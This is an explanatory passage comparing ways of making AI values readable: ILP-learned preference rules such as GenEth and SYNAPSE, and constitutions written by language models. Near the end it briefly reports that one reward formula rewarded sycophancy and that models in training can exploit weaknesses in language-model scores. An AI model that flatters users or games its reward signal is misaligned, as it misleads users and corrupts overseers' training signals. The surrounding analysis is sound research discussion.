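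An empty list still doesn't explain why the network ranks neither dish above the other. Up to one pair in ten produces an empty list.

The remaining lists also seem to have trouble with uncertain pairs. At noise levels below 1, their recall is always close to 66.7%, which is the unweighted average recall of a learner that gets every strict preference right and every uncertain pair wrong. If the published figures are unweighted averages, the lists probably match the network on most strict preferences but on very few uncertain pairs.

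### Explain the network or replace it?

Researchers disagree about whether to explain opaque models after training at all. Fossemò and colleagues argue that a surrogate leaves the network unchanged and so doesn't reduce its accuracy, whereas models readable from the start are often less accurate. The method also works with any opaque model, because ILASP needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

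They think the method is particularly useful for finding bias when the training data are unavailable. Suppose a company ranks job applicants with a neural network and won't release its training data. If the company lets an auditor run the network, the auditor can invent pairs of applicants, record the outputs and have ILASP learn a list of rules from them. If a rule favours younger applicants, the auditor has a reason to investigate age bias.

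In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. One of her reasons is that no surrogate can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original.

The recipe study's results support this objection to global surrogates. A list that disagrees with the network on at least a quarter of pairs can't fully explain how the network works. The user can run both models on a pair to see whether they agree, but they may agree for different reasons.

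This limits what the auditor can conclude. The network may use age in some of the cases where the two models disagree, even if the list doesn't mention it. If the list does mention age, that may be only because age correlates with years of experience, which the network actually uses. The auditor can check by changing only the age in many pairs and running the network again. The surrogate suggests which of many attributes to test first, but the evidence of bias comes from the network's outputs. ILASP can use only the attributes the auditor includes, so the method can't reveal a bias based on an attribute the auditor left out.

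When people's own choices are available, as they were in the recipe study, ILASP can learn from them directly. Imitating a network instead adds the surrogate's errors to the network's. If these errors were unrelated, a surrogate with 74% fidelity to a network with 83% accuracy would match the person on a little over 60% of pairs. ILASP's reported accuracy when it learned from people's choices was 77.52%. These figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody has compared rules learned from a network with rules learned from people's choices on the same held-back choices.

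Learning rules from the network was much faster than learning them from people's choices, and the resulting rules agreed with people's ratings at least as well. A network can also label as many pairs as the user wants, while a person gets tired. Replacing the network with directly learned rules would probably make predictions less accurate, so for a recipe website, keeping the network and using surrogates to look for mistakes may be a reasonable compromise. This is harder to justify where a person has a right to know the actual reason for a decision, because a surrogate's explanation can be plausible but differ from how the network made the decision.

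## Can such rules state what an AI system should value?

A car's attributes are easy to list, but people often disagree about which attributes matter in a moral choice. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, for example, includes the number of crimes committed among the attributes of its simulated kidney patients. Someone had to decide that this number might matter before including it. Researchers have still used ILP on moral questions, and in the clearest example an ethicist supplies both the attributes and the choices.

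### A principle learned from ethicists

GenEth is a program that uses ILP to learn a principle from judgements about which of two actions is ethically preferable. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, illustrate it with a car that can take control from its driver. The car has five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in its lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people. An ethicist scores each action on each duty with a whole number, positive if the action fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it. GenEth then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. These are the six training cases:

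| Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver changes lanes to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Hay bale ahead, vehicle close behind, driver brakes | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
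| Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Person ahead, driver does not brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth starts with a principle that accepts any action as at least as good as any other. It then raises the minimum difference for each duty until the principle rejects all six cases with their actions swapped. If this also shuts out a correct case, GenEth adds an alternative set of minimums. From the six cases, it learned that action A is preferable to action B if at least one of these conditions holds:

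1. A does better on staying in lane.
2. A does better on preventing collisions.
3. A does better on preventing imminent harm.
4. A does better on the speed limit and at most one point worse on imminent harm.
5. A does at most one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm.

Anderson and Anderson take this to mean, among other things, that the car should avoid collisions. But suppose the driver is about to hit an object, the car could prevent the collision by taking control, and autonomy is the only other duty at stake. Condition 2 favours taking control. Condition 5 doesn't mention collisions, so it favours leaving the driver in control. The two actions therefore tie under GenEth's definitions, which give the car no reason to prevent the crash.

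A list of four weak constraints would also reproduce all six judgements: prevent imminent harm, then stay in lane, then keep to the speed limit, then respect autonomy. This list always gives a consistent ranking, but it lets the driver crash because it doesn't mention collisions either. Adding a collision rule just above autonomy would fit the six cases equally well and prevent the crash, but a learner biased toward short lists would leave that rule out. The problem lies more in the cases than in the form of the rules, since no case depends on a collision alone.

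Much of the moral reasoning also goes into the scores, which ILP takes as given. The ethicist, rather than GenEth, supplied the judgment that speeding to a hospital prevents harm. In the last case, where the car is about to hit a person, both actions score zero on preventing collisions, and their harm scores differ by only half as much as in the hay bale case.

To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, and two medical settings. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. But only about 11 of the questions were new. The rest were training cases, and the published percentages combine the two. One of the ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%).

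*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) adds two objections to this approach: it assumes a single set of preferences for everyone affected, and the principles it learns may not correspond to values people hold.

### Rules for an agent with several values

ILP can also describe the behaviour of an agent that learned its values by another method. Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, did this for a car in a small simulated grid. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results, had taught the car to put pedestrians' safety first, passengers' safety second and reaching its destination last.

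The researchers recorded about 36,000 runs and made 4,000 examples from them, each pairing a situation with moves the car did or didn't make. ILASP searched about 300 candidate rules and took around five seconds to learn three, which fit about 70% of the examples. With the variables renamed, they are:

```
move_fast(D) :- goal_pos(D, G), G > 1, ped_pos(D, P), P > 2.
move_slow(D) :- goal_pos(D, G), G < 2, ped_pos(D, P), P > 0.
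move_slow(D) :- goal_pos(D, G), G > 2, not ped_pos(D, P), distance(P).
```

Here `D` is a direction, and `G` and `P` are the distances to the goal and to a pedestrian in that direction. These are ordinary rules, not weak constraints. They describe when the car makes each move, but not the order of its three values.

Veronese and colleagues interpret these rules as describing a car that protects pedestrians even if it has to drive more slowly. But taken literally, the first rule allows the car to drive fast if *some* pedestrian is more than two cells away, even if another is directly in front of it. The rule doesn't apply if there is no pedestrian in that direction.

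None of the rules mentions obstacles, although ILASP could have included them. This mattered when the researchers used the rules to drive the car in 1,000 random scenarios. The car hit pedestrians about as often as the original agent did (0.07 times per run, against 0.077), but it also hit obstacles 0.33 times per run, and the original agent never hit any. Veronese and colleagues attribute 79% of these obstacle collisions to a default slow move, made when no rule applied. They exclude the default moves when they conclude that the rules perform better than the agent. Even without those moves, about 0.07 obstacle collisions per run remain, so the rules preserved the value of avoiding pedestrians much better than that of avoiding obstacles.

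### The safety case for ILP

These projects are part of a broader argument that ILP could be safer than deep learning. In 2021 the argument went roughly like this.

In inductive logic programming (ILP), developers can write a requirement in logic and add it to the background knowledge, so that the learner has to respect it. With neural networks, they can usually only discourage violations during training. ILP's advantage shrinks if developers express the requirement only through examples, because a learner that tolerates mistakes may ignore some of those examples.

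Users also have more control over how an ILP system generalizes than over how a neural network does. They choose which rules the system may consider and how strongly to favor short ones, while nobody fully understands why training a network produces one model rather than another that fits the data equally well. But users who restrict the rules enough have practically written the answer by hand.

Once ILP has learned a program, a tool can test whether the program could ever violate a given requirement. This test is hard in the worst case for both logic programs and neural networks, but often easy for the small programs that ILP learns. A person can also read the program and delete or add a rule without retraining.

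The main objections were that ILP needs clean symbolic data and performs much worse than neural networks on most tasks. Values are also hard to put into logic because people disagree about them and their meaning depends on context. Hybrids of ILP and neural networks seemed likely to lose most of ILP's advantages.

ILP itself still has the first of these problems. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) used Popper, a leading ILP system, to learn how a simulated robot should build towers of blocks. They had to supply the vocabulary, the concepts to learn, the limits on the rules and the encoding of every demonstration. Popper can't use raw continuous measurements, and it may fail to find a solution in a reasonable time if it has too many options. It needed 243 examples to recover all the rules exactly,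 or 77 when the researchers picked the examples by hand.

The larger change has happened outside ILP. Vision and language models can now turn images and text into symbols, so a person no longer has to enter every fact. Language models can also write principles in plain English that rival ILP's rules in readability.

### Who supplies the predicates?

A predicate is a condition that a rule can test, such as "is a hybrid" or "is on the sidewalk". Somebody has to decide which predicates the rules may use and when each one is true. This is trivial for a car's fuel type, but it is most of the problem for "harmful", "honest" or "fair". A machine can't follow a readable rule such as "avoid harmful actions" unless it can identify which actions are harmful.

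Developers can also try to learn the definitions from choices instead of writing them by hand. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with the names of some values, then use demonstrations and pairwise comparisons to learn how well each course of action serves each value and how much weight an agent gives to each. They tested the method in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a route through a road network. A person still has to name the values, and the learned definitions are numerical reward functions, not rules.

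SYNAPSE takes its predicates from neural networks that have already learned to recognize objects. Modak, Patton and colleagues (2024), in *SYNAPSE*, built it to learn a person's idea of a good place for a robot or an autonomous car to stop. It works like this:

1. The person drives the robot to a good spot with a joystick and explains the choice. They might say that the spot is on the sidewalk, far from people and cars, and not in the way.
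2. The language model GPT-4 picks out the objects (sidewalk, person, car) and the relations (on, far from, in the way). If a relation is new, SYNAPSE asks the person what it means.
3. GPT-4 writes a program with blanks where the numbers should go, such as how far counts as "far".
4. A solver fills in the numbers so that the program fits as many of the demonstrations as possible.
5. For a new image, vision networks find the objects, estimate distances and classify the ground. The program then marks each location as good or bad.

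In simplified form, the program from step 3 might look like this:

```
good if  on(sidewalk)
    and  distance(person) > ?
    and  distance(car) > ?
    and  not in_the_way
```

When examples conflict, SYNAPSE, like ILASP, can learn a rule that fits only some of them. But it learns from demonstrations and explanations instead of pairwise choices. GPT-4 proposes the form of the rule without searching every candidate, so the form isn't guaranteed to be the best one.

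Modak and colleagues measured how well the area SYNAPSE marked as good overlapped with the area a person had marked, where 100% is a perfect match. For emergency stops, SYNAPSE learned from 29 demonstrations and scored 76% on new images from the same part of a university campus and 74% on images from a different area. SegFormer, a vision network trained on 224 images, fell from 68% to 56%. The best competitor in the different area, another system that combines networks with symbols, scored 64%. SYNAPSE also led in that area on taxi drop-offs (81% against 64%) and parking (63% against 53%).

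### When a network decides whether a condition is true

Someone reading the SYNAPSE program could still object if it ignored cars or counted half a metre as "far" from a person, but couldn't tell from the program whether the vision networks recognize people and sidewalks correctly.

Some of the settings that affect the result aren't in the program either. The object detector reports an object only above a minimum confidence level, which Modak and colleagues set to 0.25 for people and 0.5 for walls. General-purpose vision models were poor at recognizing types of ground, so the researchers trained a separate network to do this. Replacing the object detector with a different model lowered the overlap for emergency stops from 76% to 73%, and replacing GPT-4 lowered it to 72%.

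Formal proofs have the same gap. A solver could prove that the program never picks a spot within two metres of a person, but the proof would only cover people the detector has found. If the detector misses a child behind a parked car, the program can choose a spot next to the child without breaking the rule.

Errors can also add up. If a network judges each of a rule's four conditions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it judges all four correctly only about 81% of the time.

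Still, breaking a judgement into conditions makes the networks easier to test. People may disagree about whether a spot is good, but they can usually agree on whether it is on the sidewalk, so a tester can measure how often the network gets that condition right. This advantage disappears if the program has a single condition, "safe place to stop", and a network decides when it is true. The program would be easy to read, but it would not show why the network judged a spot safe.

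Borys and Stepanova recommend building complex conditions from simple ones for a similar reason. They warn that vision-language models can be unreliable when they judge a complex condition, such as whether a jug is full, in one step. It isn't clear how far this approach can work for values. A condition like "respects the driver's autonomy" may not break down into things a camera can see, as "on the sidewalk" does.

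Another problem arises when a network learns its predicates and the task together. Suppose a rule tells a car to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the network learns only from whether the car should have stopped. It could label every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light and still make no mistakes in training. A person reading the rule would approve of it. But if the same labels were later used in a rule about giving way to pedestrians, the car would give way to red lights instead of pedestrians. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* discusses such "reasoning shortcuts", in which a network's concepts satisfy the logic but don't mean what a person expects. It proposes repeatedly querying the network in formal logic and correcting it with logical constraints. SYNAPSE is less exposed to this problem because its object detector was already trained before SYNAPSE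 received any demonstrations.

### Principles written by language models

Comparisons of chatbot answers don't come with attributes such as fuel or engine size. Inverse Constitutional AI gets around this by having a language model write the rules in English and decide when they apply. A constitution, in this context, is a list of written principles for judging or training a language model. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from people's choices and work back to a constitution:

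1. A language model looks at each pair of answers and the person's choice, and suggests principles that could explain it.
2. An algorithm groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to each pair and votes for the first answer, the second, or "not relevant".
5. The principles with the most correct votes, minus incorrect ones, form the constitution. Principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs drop out.

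Language models already share many human preferences, so a model might predict the choices well without using the constitution. To rule this out, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in one dataset. With a constitution learned from 65 of these pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices in 65 other pairs, compared with 27% without a constitution. With 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%. The older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

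The method can also reveal preferences that developers may not want to copy. In two large datasets, a principle that favours overly long answers matched 57–58% of the choices it applied to. Findeis and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove people chose answers for their length, and that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well.

Later methods are meant to produce better principles. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that the original method often produced principles that fit only one example, and it instead picks the most typical principle from each group. *CDRRM* (2026) compares the chosen and rejected answers in detail and keeps only criteria that lead a language model to make the same choice. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a language model writes five sets of criteria per pair and merges them into one set for training. *What's In My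 Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for readable features in seven datasets using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent text as a small number of active features.

A list of principles still doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared several ways of combining principles on three datasets with six language models. The table gives the average share of held-back choices that each method predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two or three points.

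| How the principles combine | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote chose the same answer in only 73% of pairs. Agreement rose to 78% with the refined principles, for which a language model had rewritten weak ones after seeing where they succeeded and failed. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the language model adds preferences of its own, so its accuracy doesn't come from the constitution alone.

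The levels and weights of weak constraints determine how the constraints combine. Weak constraints also can't produce cyclic preferences, whereas a majority vote among principles can, as can a majority vote over one person's changing rankings.

### English principles and formal rules compared

A formal rule is more precise than a principle written in natural language, because every correct solver calculates the same costs from the same facts. When Clifford and colleagues had a language model apply the same principle to the same pair twice, it favoured the same answer about 81% of the time, counting only cases where it found the principle relevant both times. Two different models agreed about 72% of the time on the original principles. But a formal rule loses some of its precision if a neural network supplies its facts.

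A principle written in English, such as "Prefer the more polite answer", applies to almost any conversation, while a weak constraint applies only to options that somebody has described in its vocabulary. Neither kind of rule is likely to include a value if the options in the training choices never differed on it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a chatbot already avoids harmful answers, people comparing its answers have little reason to mention harm. In one dataset, only 2.5% of the reasons people gave for their choices mentioned safety, compared with 10.7% of the responses to a different survey that asked which values AI should follow.

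Bell and colleagues therefore add people's written reasons and general statements of values to the pairwise choices. Of 51 people, 41 preferred the resulting constitution for themselves over one from Inverse Constitutional AI. On moral grounding, 43 rated it higher, 2 lower and 6 the same. Another 50 people judged the principles one at a time and showed no clear preference for those from the new constitution. So a reader who approves each principle separately can miss what the whole list leaves out.

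This kind of survey is easier to run with English principles, because participants don't have to learn a notation, but formal rules are easier to check by machine. A solver can search every possible car for a counterexample to a formal rule. Developers can only test an English principle on sample conversations, because nobody can list every possible conversation.

Developers can write the conditions in English and combine them with a formula. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on each of these criteria, and a weighted sum of the scores becomes the reward for training. The researchers fitted the weights to a language model's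 rankings of answers, much as ILASP fits rules to a person's choices.

Reading the weights showed that the formula mistakenly rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. After Gaebler and colleagues changed the formula to penalize it, the trained models were much less influenced by users' stated opinions, even on topics absent from the training data. In another experiment, they used preference data with a gender bias. Ordinary neural reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the weighted criteria reproduced much less of it.

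The scores still come from a language model, and Gaebler and colleagues cite evidence that models in training can exploit weaknesses in such scores. The weighted sum also has no strict priorities. When the researchers raised the weight for fulfilling requests, the trained models became more helpful but also more harmful.

Priority levels that put "avoid harm" above "be helpful" would not necessarily solve this. If the language model gave two harmless answers harm scores of 1 and 2 out of 10, the top rule would favor the first, however helpful the second was. The developers could treat all scores below some threshold as equal, but they would have to choose the threshold, and a scoring error near it could override every lower rule.
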